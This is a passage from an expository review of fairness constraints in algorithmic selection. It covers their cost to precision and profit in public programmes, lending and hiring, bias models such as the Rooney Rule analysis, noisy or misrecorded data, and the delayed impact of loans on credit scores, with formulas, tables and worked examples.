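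Every programme had a sizeable disparity before the adjustment. In Johnson County, recall was about 50% higher for white people, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250%. Group cut-offs greatly reduced these gaps, although the result was erratic for Hispanic people in Johnson County, who made up 11% of the population. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four programmes. Across all the models tried in one Johnson County test period, the average change in precision was −0.0006, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. On a list of 500, that is an average loss of about a third of a correct selection, and a typical model gained or lost about four.

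Rodolfa and colleagues report that the differences in precision were statistically insignificant, with p-values between 0.47 and 0.84, but this does not show that there was no loss. They had only five to ten test periods per programme, and a test on so few could easily miss a small loss. On El Salvador's list, a loss of one percentage point amounts to 100 students. Their conclusion is better supported by the size of the differences, all below one percentage point, and by the Johnson County result, which held at every list length they tried. A confidence interval narrow enough to rule out any loss that mattered would be stronger evidence than a high p-value.

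That kind of evidence takes a lot of data. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection*, treat the data needed to verify a fairness rule as a cost separate from lost performance. They show that the number of observations required grows with the inverse square of the distance between a policy's true disparity and the permitted limit. If the limit is 5 points, confirming that a policy with a gap of 4.5 complies takes about four times as much data as for a policy with a gap of 4. The same arithmetic applies to small losses of precision, so detecting a half-point loss takes roughly four times as much data as detecting a one-point loss.

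### What could reconcile the two results

Part of the disagreement comes from the units, because the 9% is a rise in bad outcomes while Rodolfa and colleagues measured precision. If 10% of the roughly 2,364 defendants released in Broward County under the single cut-off later had a violent arrest, that would be 236 people, and a 9% rise would add 21. Spread over 1,013 detentions, those 21 cases amount to a fall in precision of 2 percentage points. For El Salvador, the conversion can be done in reverse, from precision to bad outcomes. About 300,000 students enter the data each year, and about 75,000 of them drop out. A list of 10,000 students with twice the average dropout rate would include 5,000 of the dropouts and miss 70,000. Losing a full percentage point of precision would raise the number missed by 100, or 0.14%. Both calculations are illustrations, not findings from either study.

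The fairness criteria also differed, and there is direct evidence that the choice of criterion affects the size of the loss. *Resource-Constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss of precision on six standard datasets while keeping the number of people selected fixed, so any loss came from selecting different people, not more or fewer. The table gives the average loss over every selection rate from 1% to 100%.

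| Dataset and outcome | Disadvantaged group | Gap in base rates | Loss, demographic parity | Loss, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census, high income | Women | 19.5 points | 2.5 points | 0.9 points |
| Broward County, not reoffending | Black defendants | 24.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Dutch census, prestigious job | Women | 29.9 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| US law schools, passing the bar exam | Non-white students | 19.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
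| Celebrity photographs, wearing earrings | Men | 29.8 | 6.9 | 0.9 |
| Skin images, skin cancer | Patients with darker skin | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Equal opportunity led to a smaller loss than demographic parity in every dataset. It usually reallocates fewer places, because it allows selection rates to differ when base rates do. In the Broward data, the loss was about half as large. Rodolfa and colleagues imposed equal opportunity, which probably explains some of the difference between a 9% loss and almost none. However, these are benchmark tasks, and some, such as predicting who is wearing earrings, don't correspond to a real selection decision.

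Goethals and colleagues then changed one feature of the census data at a time. Narrowing the gap in base rates lowered the cost. Shrinking the disadvantaged group also lowered it, since fewer places had to move between groups. So did adding random noise to everybody's data, because a worse model separates the groups less sharply and leaves less utility to lose. Adding noise only to the disadvantaged group's data raised the cost, much faster for equal opportunity than for demographic parity.

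These results come from one dataset, so applying them to the two older studies is inference. Group size fits the pattern, since Broward's detention rates imply that a little over half of the defendants were Black, which is close to the proportion at which fairness constraints reduced utility most. Noise is harder to judge because neither study had a very accurate model.

The size of the shift may also explain the difference, though nobody tested this directly. If two groups contain equal numbers of people with the outcome, the list is equally precise in both, and recall is 50% higher in one, that group has 60% of the successes. Closing the gap then moves about 10% of the places. Demographic parity in Broward moved 17%. Under the small-shift formula, the loss grows with the square of the shift, so this difference alone would make the loss in Broward almost three times as large.

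Rodolfa and colleagues prefer a hypothesis about the people near the cut-off. Their programmes reach only a small, high-risk part of the population, where they expect to find many people with the outcome both just above and just below the line. Small changes in the cut-offs would then be enough to equalise recall. If this is right, fairness should reduce utility only a little when places are scarce and more when they are plentiful, which later researchers have been able to check.

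### When places are scarce

The later evidence supports the hypothesis only in part. Goethals and colleagues measured the loss of precision at each selection rate. The loss was highest at low rates in four of the six datasets, including the Broward data, but at middle rates in the Dutch census and at high rates in the law school data. They found that fairness caused almost no loss of precision on a very short list only when the base rate was much higher than the selection rate and the model was good enough.

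At least two of the four programmes appear to meet the condition about base rates. El Salvador could support about 3% of students, while 25% dropped out, and San Jose's list covered about 11% of properties, while 43% had serious violations. Both groups have so many suitable candidates that a selector can replace one with another without much harm. Broward County differs because its court would detain 30% of defendants, and violent rearrest there is much rarer than serious violations in San Jose.

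Some of the apparent conflict again comes from how the loss is measured. Each swap loses at most one success, so a programme cannot lose more successes than it has places. With very few places, the loss must be small compared with the number of people who need help, but it can still be a large share of what the programme achieves. A clinic with ten appointments might lose five of its ten good referrals, a small number in a city with thousands of patients.

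Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, prove that the price of equal opportunity has no upper limit when places are few and the selector knows much more about one group than the other. In an invented example, an agency has 200 places and two groups of 20,000 people, each with 2,000 who would benefit. The agency has good records on group 1 and can identify everyone in it who would benefit, but it can identify none of those in group 2. With no constraint, it gives all 200 places to people in group 1, all of whom benefit.

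Equal opportunity requires the agency to reach the same share of the 2,000 people in each group who would benefit. In group 2 it can only choose at random, so nine out of ten places there go to someone who does not benefit. The agency therefore gives 18 places to group 1 and 182 to group 2, and about 36 people benefit. Demographic parity would split the places evenly, and 110 people would benefit. If only 200 people in each group would benefit, the total under equal opportunity falls to about 4. Equal opportunity lost less utility than demographic parity in all six datasets, but it loses far more in this example.

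Bachmat and Livni Navon propose comparing each group's successes with the most the agency could achieve by giving that group every place, which in the example is 200 for group 1 and 20 for group 2. The rule then gives each group 100 places and helps 110 people. They prove that the price of fairness is bounded under this version. Their result concerns possible populations and doesn't show how often real ones resemble the example, but it agrees with the noise experiment on the census data. Rodolfa and colleagues also expected larger losses where a model predicts much worse for one group.

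In all these calculations the selector may use a different cut-off for each group, which the law often restricts. Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected race-specific cut-offs for detention to face strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply under the equal protection clause. To stay within such limits, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, used one cut-off for everybody and a hard cap on the number of people selected. They gave weights to missed cases, wasted places and the gap in recall, and tested many combinations on three datasets. In over 80% of the settings, the cap determined the cut-off and the weights made no difference. With a fixed ranking, one cut-off and a fixed number of places, only one list is possible, so the selector can make the selection fairer only by changing the score or adding places.

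A selector can reach demographic parity without taking a place from anybody by adding places, and Goethals and colleagues give an upper bound on how many are needed. If the disadvantaged group makes up 30% of applicants and the overall selection rate is 20%, their bound implies that the selector has to select at most another 8.6% of all applicants.

### Recent measurements in lending and hiring

The newest estimates in lending measure fairness by how much rejected applicants would have to change to be approved (Fang, Chen and Ansell 2026, *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*). If one applicant needs another $200 of income and a comparable one needs $400, the burden is unequal even if the lender approves their groups at the same rate. In real mortgage data, rejected women would have had to change more than rejected men, including under models that met standard fairness criteria.

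Fang and colleagues then added a penalty for this gap when training the model. When they treated each financial characteristic as separate, the penalty cut the gap by more than half, while predictive performance changed modestly and credit losses stayed broadly stable. When they also modelled how a change in one characteristic affects others, the penalty cut the gap by over 90%, but predictions worsened more and credit losses rose. The lender's risk-adjusted return fell but stayed positive in both versions. This resembles the bank example, where closing the first half of the gap cost much less than closing the second.

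The profit figures in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) need care because every model in the comparison lost money. The paper reports that demographic parity generally cost more than equal opportunity, which matches the six datasets, and that racial gaps cost more to close than gender gaps. It assumed 10% interest and a 70% loss on each default, so a loan broke even only if the applicant had an 87.5% chance of repaying. The baseline lost $180,000, and a model that ignored group membership lost $154,000. A lender that refused everybody would have lost nothing, so the baseline was not the best unconstrained policy. Improving on it does not show that fairness raises profit, and percentage losses of profit mean little when the baseline made no profit.

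The law may prevent even a lender with no fairness goal from using its most profitable policy. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a large American online lending platform, found that the risk model was miscalibrated across groups. Including race and gender in the model would correct this but violate fair lending law. In such cases, a lender cannot legally earn the theoretical maximum profit, so a price of fairness measured from that maximum overstates what the lender gives up.

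In hiring, an algorithm often only draws up the shortlist, and a hiring manager makes the final choice. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025), in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, used records of 799,108 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight American technology companies to simulate a rule that shortlists equal numbers of men and women. For jobs where women were a minority of applicants, they made up 31% of applicants. Under the rule, they would have made up 50% of the shortlist but only an estimated 41% of hires, and 36% of hires in engineering.

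Equal shortlists can lead to unequal hires even if managers are unbiased. When fewer women apply, the algorithm has to go further down its ranking of women to fill half the shortlist. A manager who values the same things as the algorithm will then tend to prefer the men. If the manager's criteria are unrelated to the algorithm's, the manager hires equal numbers of men and women. Parasurama and Ipeirotis therefore tested an algorithm that keeps the shortlist equal but chooses men and women whom the manager is likely to rate similarly. It produced the most diverse hires of the seven methods they compared, with little loss of quality.

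However, their data do not measure how well people did the job, so they generated quality scores by assuming how closely the algorithm's and the manager's ratings track true ability. The diversity figures are therefore estimates from real applications, while the cost depends largely on these assumptions. The cost estimate in *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025) calls for the same caution because its candidates were simulated. It models an employer searching through candidates to fill a limited number of positions. With 20 positions and moderately biased information about the minority group, demographic parity lowered the employer's utility by less than 6%.

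## When does a constraint improve the selector's own results?

The earlier proofs that a constraint never raises the selector's utility assume that the selector knows each applicant's probability of success. Real selectors must estimate it, and they can make different errors for different groups. They may underrate one group, treat a noisy score as precise, or learn from records that misstate how a group performed. A constraint can then correct part of the error, but only under certain conditions.

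### A committee that underrates one group

In 2002 the National Football League adopted the Rooney Rule, which requires a team looking for a head coach to interview at least one minority candidate. Companies including Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft later adopted versions of it. Critics worry that the rule puts weaker candidates on the shortlist, while supporters reply that biased committees overlook strong ones. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when each side is right.

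In their model, a committee chooses finalists from n majority applicants and q × n minority applicants, where q is at most 1. Each applicant has a potential, such as a researcher's lifetime citations, and the committee wants the finalists with the highest total potential. It judges majority applicants correctly but, without realising it, divides every minority applicant's potential by a bias factor β. In both groups, the chance that an applicant's true potential is at least t is t^−(1+δ), a power law in which a small δ means that a few people have enormous potential. With δ = 1, one applicant in four has a potential of at least 2, and one in a hundred has at least 10.

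The rule has an effect only if the committee would otherwise choose all its finalists from the majority. The committee must then replace the last of them with the minority applicant it rates highest. Let R be the newcomer's average true potential divided by that of the person replaced. With two finalists and many applicants,

R = q^(1/(1+δ)) × [1 − (1 + 1/x)^(−s) × (1 + s/(1 + x))] / [s × (1 + x)^(−1−s)],

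where s = δ/(1 + δ) and x = q / β^(1+δ). The rule improves the shortlist on average exactly when R is above 1. For δ = 1 the formula simplifies to

R = 2√q × [(1 + x)^1.5 − √x × (x + 1.5)], with x = q/β².

| Bias factor β | R with equal numbers of applicants | R with half as many minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 1.27 | 1.02 |
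| 5 | 1.51 | 1.15 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.41 |

With equal numbers of minority and majority applicants, the rule starts to improve the shortlist at a bias factor of about 1.85, at which the committee sees a minority applicant with a potential of 10 as having 5.4. With half as many minority applicants as majority applicants, the factor has to reach about 2.86. Below these values, the rule makes the shortlist worse on average. At a factor of 1.5 with equal numbers, it changes the shortlist 48% of the time, and the added applicant then has on average 12% less potential than the person replaced.

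In the bottom row, the committee has unlimited bias and ranks every majority applicant above every minority applicant. With δ = 1, the second-best majority applicant has on average half the potential of the best majority applicant, and the best minority applicant has √q times the potential of the best majority applicant. The rule therefore raises the expected potential of a shortlist of two if √q is above one half, or q above one quarter. If q is below one quarter, no amount of bias makes the rule do so.

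The rule can also lower the average even when the newcomer is the better candidate more often than not. With equal numbers and a bias factor of 1.7, the newcomer has more potential than the person replaced 55% of the time, but R is only 0.95. Because potential follows a power law, the rule occasionally removes someone exceptional, and that loss outweighs many small improvements.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if the rule improves the committee's results with a given number of finalists, it also does so with one more. For equal numbers and δ = 1, the threshold is about 1.45 with three finalists and 1.30 with four. The distribution of potential also matters. If potential has a maximum and the groups are equally large, the rule helps with a shortlist of two at any level of bias, provided there are enough applicants. Many people in both groups are then close to the maximum, so the biased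 committee shortlists no one from the minority, even though the best minority applicant usually has more potential than the second-best majority applicant.

How would an organisation know how biased its committee is? If the committee has made m hires and N of them came from the minority, the most likely bias factor under this model is

β = ((m/N − 1) × q)^(1/(1+δ)).

With equal numbers of applicants and δ = 1, a committee that has hired 4 minority candidates out of 20 has an estimated bias factor of 2, just enough to justify the rule. The estimate assumes that the groups have the same distribution of potential. If the distributions differ, the formula counts the difference as bias.

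The committee never sees the gain, because by its own ratings the rule replaces a better candidate with a worse one whenever it changes the selection. Kleinberg and Raghavan therefore compare the rule to delegation, in which an organisation that cannot judge the candidates restricts the choices of a committee that can. An organisation that knew β could do better by multiplying the minority candidates' ratings by it, so the rule is for cases where nobody can make that correction reliably.

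### Larger quotas and people in more than one group

The Rooney Rule reserves one place, but a selector could reserve more. Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022) describe earlier work which found that, if evaluators underrate only one group, reserving some minimum number of places for that group recovers nearly all the potential lost to the bias. Their own paper, *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, studies people who belong to several underrated groups at once, for whom the groups' bias factors multiply.

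Suppose 400 people apply for 100 places, with 100 applicants from each combination of two races and two sexes. Potential is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every combination. The committee halves its rating of women and of Black applicants, so it rates Black women at a quarter of their true potential.

| Rule | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Total potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
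| None | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 78.0 |
| At least 50 women and at least 50 Black people | 33 | 17 | 17 | 33 | 86.1 |
| At least 25 from each combination | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 87.5 |

The second rule distorts the selection in a new way, although it looks proportionate. A Black woman counts towards both quotas, so choosing one lets the committee give another place to a white man, whose potential it does not discount. The committee therefore selects too many Black women and white men, and too few white women and Black men.

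The loss here is small, under 2%. Mehrotra and colleagues prove that under general conditions no set of quotas for single groups can recover the full utility, and that in some cases with evenly spread potential even the best such quotas recover only eight ninths of it. Quotas for each combination of groups can come as close as desired to the full utility. These quotas only have to be roughly proportional to the number of applicants in each combination, so the selector does not need to know how biased its evaluators are. However, this result again requires potential to have the same distribution in every combination. If the distributions differ, proportional quotas can reduce the selector's utility even if they remove the bias.

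### Do the evaluators become less biased?

A committee that interviews people it would have overlooked might learn to rate them more accurately. In *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term*, Celis, Hays and colleagues (2020) modelled a panel that repeatedly draws up a shortlist, sees the true potential of the people it chose, and adjusts its bias. Without a rule, the bias falls at a rate of roughly 1/n, where n is the total number of candidates. If the panel must reserve ℓ of its k places for the underrated group, the rate is roughly 1/(k − ℓ + 1). With 100 candidates and one of five places reserved, the rate is roughly 1/5, compared with 1/100 without the rule.

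The direction of this result follows from three assumptions: the groups are equally good, the panel always learns the true potential of the people it picks, and its ratings of the underrated group can only be too low. People picked from that group therefore never turn out worse than the panel expected, so it never sees evidence that supports its bias. A real panel, however, may learn little from an interview, or may explain away a good performance.

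Celis and colleagues also ran an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants chose repeatedly among tiles of two colours that stood for candidates from two groups. The displayed values understated one colour, and participants learned the true values after each round. Those who had to include some tiles of the underrated colour chose more of them than the rule required, and more than participants without a rule did, without losing much value. The experiment shows that people can learn from forced choices that a group is undervalued. It is weaker evidence about prejudice, because people rarely have strong feelings about tiles and employers rarely get such prompt and accurate feedback.

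### Scores that are noisier for one group

A selector can also choose badly without underrating anybody if its scores are less precise for one group, perhaps because it has less experience judging that group or because a test measures the group's ability less reliably. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit and Differential Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2021) compares a selector that simply takes the highest scores with one that knows how noisy each group's scores are.

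In their model, an applicant's score is true quality plus random noise, and the noise has a larger spread in one group. If quality has mean μ and variance η² in both groups, and the noise in a group has variance σ², the best estimate of an applicant's quality is

μ + η²/(η² + σ²) × (score − μ).

The noisier the score, the closer the estimate of an applicant's quality is to the average. In one of the paper's settings, μ = 1, η = 1, and the noise spread is 3 in one group and 0.2 in the other. An applicant from the noisy group who scores 4 has an expected quality of 1.3, because most of that score is luck. An applicant from the other group with the same score has an expected quality of 3.9.

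The noisy group makes up 40% of applicants in this setting. If the selector has places for a tenth of all applicants, the model gives these results:

| Policy | Selection rate, noisy group | Selection rate, other group | Average quality of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest scores | 23% | 1% | 1.57 |
| Demographic parity | 10% | 10% | 2.25 |
| Take the highest expected quality | 0.1% | 17% | 2.47 |

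For a selector who takes scores at face value, demographic parity raises average quality by 44%. Emelianov and colleagues prove that if the groups have the same distribution of quality and the scores are right on average, demographic parity helps such a selector unless exactly half the applicants get places, in which case it makes no difference.

For a selector who knows the noise levels, parity lowers average quality, here by about 9%. The loss has a limit. If the noisy group's share of applicants is w and its scores are v times as spread out as the other group's, the best average quality is at most

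1 + w(v − 1) / (w + (1 − w)v)

times the average under parity, as long as at most half the applicants get places and mean quality is not negative. In this setting v is about 3.1 and the limit is 1.37, while the actual ratio is 1.10. However noisy the scores become, the ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − w), which is below 2 if the noisy group is a minority.

Parity takes places from the group with noisier scores if the selector trusts raw scores, but gives that group more places if the selector adjusts for the noise. If a selector has less data on a minority and does not adjust for this, parity would therefore reduce the number of minority applicants selected. Emelianov and colleagues find this counter-intuitive and suggest that selectors in that position usually do adjust.

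The gain is not guaranteed if the scores are also biased. Suppose the noisy group's scores are 1 point too low on average, with the other numbers unchanged. The noise raises the group's share of top scores and the bias lowers it, so the errors partly cancel. Parity still improves quality at low selection rates, but lowers it at some rates between 32% and 50%.

Simulations with other distributions of quality gave results similar to those for the normal distribution, with gains from parity of up to 60% and losses of at most 0.1% for a selector who trusts raw scores. Emelianov and colleagues also used results from India's 2009 engineering entrance exam, with nearly 385,000 students. They treated the exam grade as true quality and added noise to it. When the noise was much larger for women, parity raised the average grade of the students selected by up to about 20%. When the noise was the same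 for both sexes, parity lowered the average by about 2% at low selection rates, because more men had very high grades. The effect of parity therefore depended heavily on the noise, but the researchers chose the noise, so these results do not show how large it is in real exams.

Parity is also a rough remedy. A selector who is allowed to use group membership and can estimate the noise does better by adjusting the scores, as the last row of the table shows. Without permission to use group membership, a selector can neither adjust the scores this way nor apply parity directly. Parity is most useful to a selector who can count people by group but does not know how reliable each group's scores are.

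### Outcome records that are wrong

Both models concern errors in judging applicants. Errors in the records of how earlier applicants turned out are harder to notice, because selectors check their results against the same records.

Suppose an employer has records of 800 past recruits, 600 from an advantaged group and 200 from a disadvantaged one. Half of each group passed an entry test. In both groups, 80% of those who passed the test did well in the job, and so did 20% of those who failed it. But supervisors recorded half of the disadvantaged recruits who did well as having done badly.

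| | Recruits | Recorded successes | True successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group, passed | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Advantaged group, failed | 300 | 60 | 60 |
| Disadvantaged group, passed | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Disadvantaged group, failed | 100 | 10 | 20 |

The employer gains 1 from a success and loses 1 from a failure, so it breaks even at a 50% success rate. The recorded success rate for people from the disadvantaged group who passed the test is only 40%. Without a constraint, an employer now facing 800 similar applicants would hire only the 300 in the advantaged group who passed.

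Equal opportunity requires the employer to select the same share of recorded successes in each group. Hiring everyone who passed does this, since it selects 240 of 300 recorded successes in one group and 40 of 50 in the other, or 80% of each.

| Policy | Utility according to the records | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 180 | 180 |
| Equal opportunity | 160 | 240 |

The records show an 11% loss, while the employer actually gains 33%.

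*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves a general version of this result. Equal opportunity works because the supervisors' errors were equally likely for any successful person in the disadvantaged group, whether or not that person had passed the test. The errors therefore reduce the number of recorded successes but not the share of them who passed. As a result, the policy that is best for true outcomes still satisfies the constraint when it is measured on the false records, and the employer does not need to know how common the errors are.

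The result has conditions. The groups must have the same base rate, the best policy must select the same share of each, and its error rate must also be the same in each. Write r for the disadvantaged group's share of the population, e for the chance that a person's outcome differs from what the best policy predicts, and m for the share of the group's successes recorded as failures. For errors of this kind, equal opportunity leads to the best true policy if

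(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r × ((1 − e)(1 − 2m) − e) > 0.

This means that hiring the promising people in both groups must still look profitable overall on the records. In the example, the left side is 0.40. If the disadvantaged group is too large or the outcomes are too unpredictable, hiring nobody also meets the constraint and looks more profitable on the records. The condition holds for any amount of misrecording if r is at most one quarter and e is below one third.

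Blum and Stangl also considered records that are missing instead of wrong. Equal opportunity works there too, but demographic parity can fail. For example, half of each group might pass the test, with everyone who passes succeeding and everyone else failing. If half of the disadvantaged group's successes are missing, only a third of that group's remaining records belong to people who passed. The best policy would then seem to violate parity, so the employer would have to choose another. Equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, fails when successes have been recorded as failures. In the employer's records, the best policy selects 20% of the failures in one group and 40% in the other, because many of the second group's recorded failures were successes.

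*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) extended the result to any distribution of applicants, provided that the most accurate policy is itself fair and stays the most accurate by a sufficient margin. The fairness condition is the harder one to meet. An equal opportunity constraint can help a selector recover a fair policy despite biased data, but if the policy that is truly most accurate violates equal opportunity, the constraint excludes it whether or not the data are biased.

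Controlled experiments support the same point. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) added increasing amounts of bias to a dataset, measured accuracy against the unbiased version, and found that fairness often improved accuracy once they accounted for the bias. Their evidence is limited because, as a NeurIPS reviewer of the paper pointed out, all the data were synthetic and the method assumed access to unlabelled data that were already fair. *How to be fair?* (2024) adds that every other fairness method in the comparison failed when the bias affected which people were in the data rather than how their outcomes were recorded.

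Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, proved that for any biased dataset there is some ideal population in which a single policy is both fair and as accurate as possible. On the biased data, that policy still appears to sacrifice accuracy. The proof does not show that the selector actually faces this ideal population. The employer's records would look the same if the supervisors had been accurate and the disadvantaged group really did succeed half as often. In that case, the employer would have lost the full 20 units by imposing equal opportunity.

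### The case that fairness nearly always costs accuracy

In *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) try to refute work of this kind, including that of Dutta and colleagues and the study of four public programmes described earlier. They argue that fairness and accuracy almost always conflict when fairness is defined in terms of the causes of a disparity.

Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish three ways in which sex, for example, can be linked to salary. The link is direct if employers pay men more for the same work. It is indirect if sex affects education or choice of job, which then affect salary. It is spurious if the men and women in the data also differ in something that sex does not cause, such as age. A causal fairness constraint requires predictions to be free of one or more of these links. They trained models with each combination of constraints and measured how much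 worse the predictions became.

On American census data from 2018, removing the indirect link from salary predictions increased error the most. Removing the direct link narrowed the gap between men and women by the largest amount for each unit of lost accuracy. For predictions of reoffending in Broward County, removing the indirect effect of race reduced a standard measure of how well a model ranks people by about 12%, removing the spurious effect reduced it by about 6%, and removing the direct effect barely reduced it.

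Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of constraint. Plecko and Bareinboim note that papers reporting no trade-off often use equalized odds, which always permits a perfect predictor, so the loss of utility can be negligible when predictions are good. A causal constraint can exclude even a perfect predictor. If women in the data earn less directly because of their sex, a model that predicts every salary correctly violates a constraint against a direct effect of sex on predicted salary. This explanation fits the four public programmes less well, because their models were far from perfect and equal opportunity still reduced utility very little.

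The larger difference is in what counts as the truth. Plecko and Bareinboim measure loss as the distance between a prediction and the recorded outcome. By that measure, a constraint can never improve on an unconstrained model with enough data. They would find that the employer loses 20 units, while Blum and Stangl would find a gain of 60, because Blum and Stangl compare the policy with what people actually did. These two results for the same policy do not contradict each other. Dutta and colleagues themselves found the loss on recorded data that Plecko and Bareinboim present as a refutation.

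The right calculation for a selector depends on how reliable its records are. In the example, hiring the people from the disadvantaged group who passed the test is profitable if supervisors recorded more than a fifth of their successes as failures, because their true success rate is then above 50%, not the recorded 40%. If supervisors misrecorded less than a fifth, hiring them causes a real loss, but a smaller one than the records show. The same reasoning applies to a lender whose credit scores underestimate one group's chances of repaying. The earlier doubts about arrest records in Broward County also apply to the measured loss from removing the effects of race there.

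## Does being selected more often help the disadvantaged group?

Selecting more people from a disadvantaged group, as a bank or a college might, helps the group only if the people added mostly do well, because a borrower who defaults may end up worse off than one whom the bank refused. Liu and colleagues modeled this in 2018, and much of the later work on delayed impact (the effect of a decision on people's later scores, qualifications or welfare) builds on their model.

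### From loans to credit scores

The model covers a single round of decisions. Each applicant has a score, which determines the probability p of success. The selector chooses by score, the people it selects succeed or fail, and their scores then rise or fall. In the simulation mentioned earlier, a borrower gains 75 points by repaying and loses 150 by defaulting, so the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

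Refusal leaves a score unchanged on average. The group's mean change is therefore

Σ (share of the group at each score) × (probability of selection at that score) × (expected change at that score).

Take the bank with 500 applicants again, 100 of them from group A.

| Probability of repaying | People in group A | Bank's expected gain per loan | Borrower's expected score change |
|---|---|---|---|
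| 0.95 | 10 | 0.75 | +63.75 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 0.25 | +41.25 |
| 0.75 | 20 | −0.25 | +18.75 |
| 0.5 | 20 | −1.5 | −37.5 |
| 0.3 | 30 | −2.5 | −82.5 |

The bank's and borrowers' interests conflict only for the 20 people at 0.75, who would gain from loans on which the bank expects to lose money. Without a constraint, the bank lends to the top 30 people, and the group's mean change is (10 × 63.75 + 20 × 41.25) / 100 = 14.6 points.

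### The outcome curve

Suppose the bank raises its lending rate in group A from zero, always taking the most promising applicants first. The mean score change climbs to 14.6 points at a rate of 30% and peaks at 18.4 at 50%. It then falls to 10.9 at 70%, reaches zero at about 83%, and ends at −13.9 when everyone gets a loan. Liu and colleagues call the graph of mean score change against lending rate the outcome curve.

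The curve is concave, meaning it gets steadily less steep and then turns down. Raising the selection rate adds the people just below the current cut-off, so the slope at any rate is the expected change for a person at the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off further adds people with a lower expected change, so the slope can only fall.

The group's gain depends on the bank ranking applicants well. If the bank chose borrowers in group A at random, the group's mean score would fall by 0.139 points for each percentage point increase in the lending rate. At a 50% lending rate, it would fall by 6.9 points instead of rising by 18.4. Liu and colleagues prove that, for a given selection rate, selecting the applicants above a cut-off score is best for both the institution and the group, as long as the institution's utility and the expected change in an applicant's score both rise with the applicant's current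 score.

A policy does active harm if the group's mean falls, and relative harm if the group does worse than under unconstrained selection. In the example the curve divides like this:

| Lending rate in group A | Result for group A |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | Relative harm: the group gains less than 14.6 |
| 30% to 60% | Relative improvement, with the peak at 50% |
| 60% to 83% | Relative harm, though the mean still rises |
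| Above 83% | Active harm |

### Where each policy lands on the curve

Unconstrained selection does no active harm if the selector has more to lose, relative to what it can gain, than the applicant. The bank breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8 and its borrowers at two thirds, so any loan that is profitable for the bank on average also benefits the borrower on average. This guarantee fails if repaid loans earn the lender enough to cover many defaults. For example, a lender that gained as much from a repayment as it lost on a default would lend to anybody with a repayment probability above one half, and borrowers between one half and two thirds would lose points on average.

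Demographic parity never lowers the disadvantaged group's selection rate, but how far it raises the rate depends on the group's share of the applicants.

| Group A's share of applicants | Lending rate under parity | Group A's mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Above 75% | 30% | 14.6 |
| 50% to 75% | 40% | 16.5 |
| One seventh to 50% | 50% | 18.4 |
| Below one seventh | 70% | 10.9 |

Parity is most likely to overshoot when the disadvantaged group is a small minority. With group A at 20% of applicants, parity takes the group to the top of its curve. At 10%, it overshoots, and the group does worse than if the bank had ignored fairness. The people in group A are the same in both cases, but the bank would give up more by refusing good customers in group B when group B is a larger share of applicants. Once group B is more than six times as large as group A, the bank would rather make losing loans in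 group A than turn those customers away, as described earlier, so it lends to 70% of both groups.

In this example, parity does no active harm at any population share, because the bank never raises the common rate above the 70% it would choose for group B alone. If group B were more than ten times as large as group A and better off, with 60 people in every 100 at 0.95 and another 30 at 0.85, the bank would lend to 90% of each group, and group A's mean score would fall by 5.6 points. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to group A at the rate the bank would choose for group B alone would lower group A's mean, parity does active harm whenever group A's share is small enough.

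Equal opportunity can also overshoot. When group A makes up 10% of applicants, the bank lends to 64% of the group and the mean change is 13.0, better than under parity but still below 14.6. When the group makes up 20%, the bank lends to 50% of it under both rules. Neither criterion is always better for the group. Liu and colleagues found cases where parity harms the group and equal opportunity helps it, and cases where the reverse is true.

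They do identify one situation where equal opportunity is safer than parity. In this situation, the two groups' scores have the same distribution except that group A's are all lower by a fixed amount, the chance of repaying rises linearly with the score, and group A would gain if the bank lent to everybody above the group's own average. Equal opportunity then improves group A's mean whenever parity does, and at some population shares it improves the mean while parity lowers it. When the groups have equal true positive rates, group B still has the higher selection rate, so the bank can keep its good customers in group B without lending as far down the list in group A as parity would require.

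The opposite failure is also possible: equal opportunity can select fewer people from the disadvantaged group than a bank with no constraint. An example adapted from Liu and colleagues has two groups of 100 people each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who repay with probability 0.9 | 80 | 90 |
| Everyone else | 20 people at 0.1 | 10 people at 0.7 |
| Unconstrained selection rate | 80% | 90% |
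| Selected, among those who would repay | 97% | 92% |

Group A is worse off at every level, yet its true positive rate is higher, because its remaining 20 people are so unlikely to repay that almost all the members who would repay are above the cut-off. The cheapest way for the bank to equalise the rates is to refuse about four of group A's good applicants. They would have gained 52.5 points each on average, so refusing them lowers group A's mean change from 42.0 to 39.7. Large inequality within the disadvantaged group produces this result.

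### The simulation with 2003 credit scores

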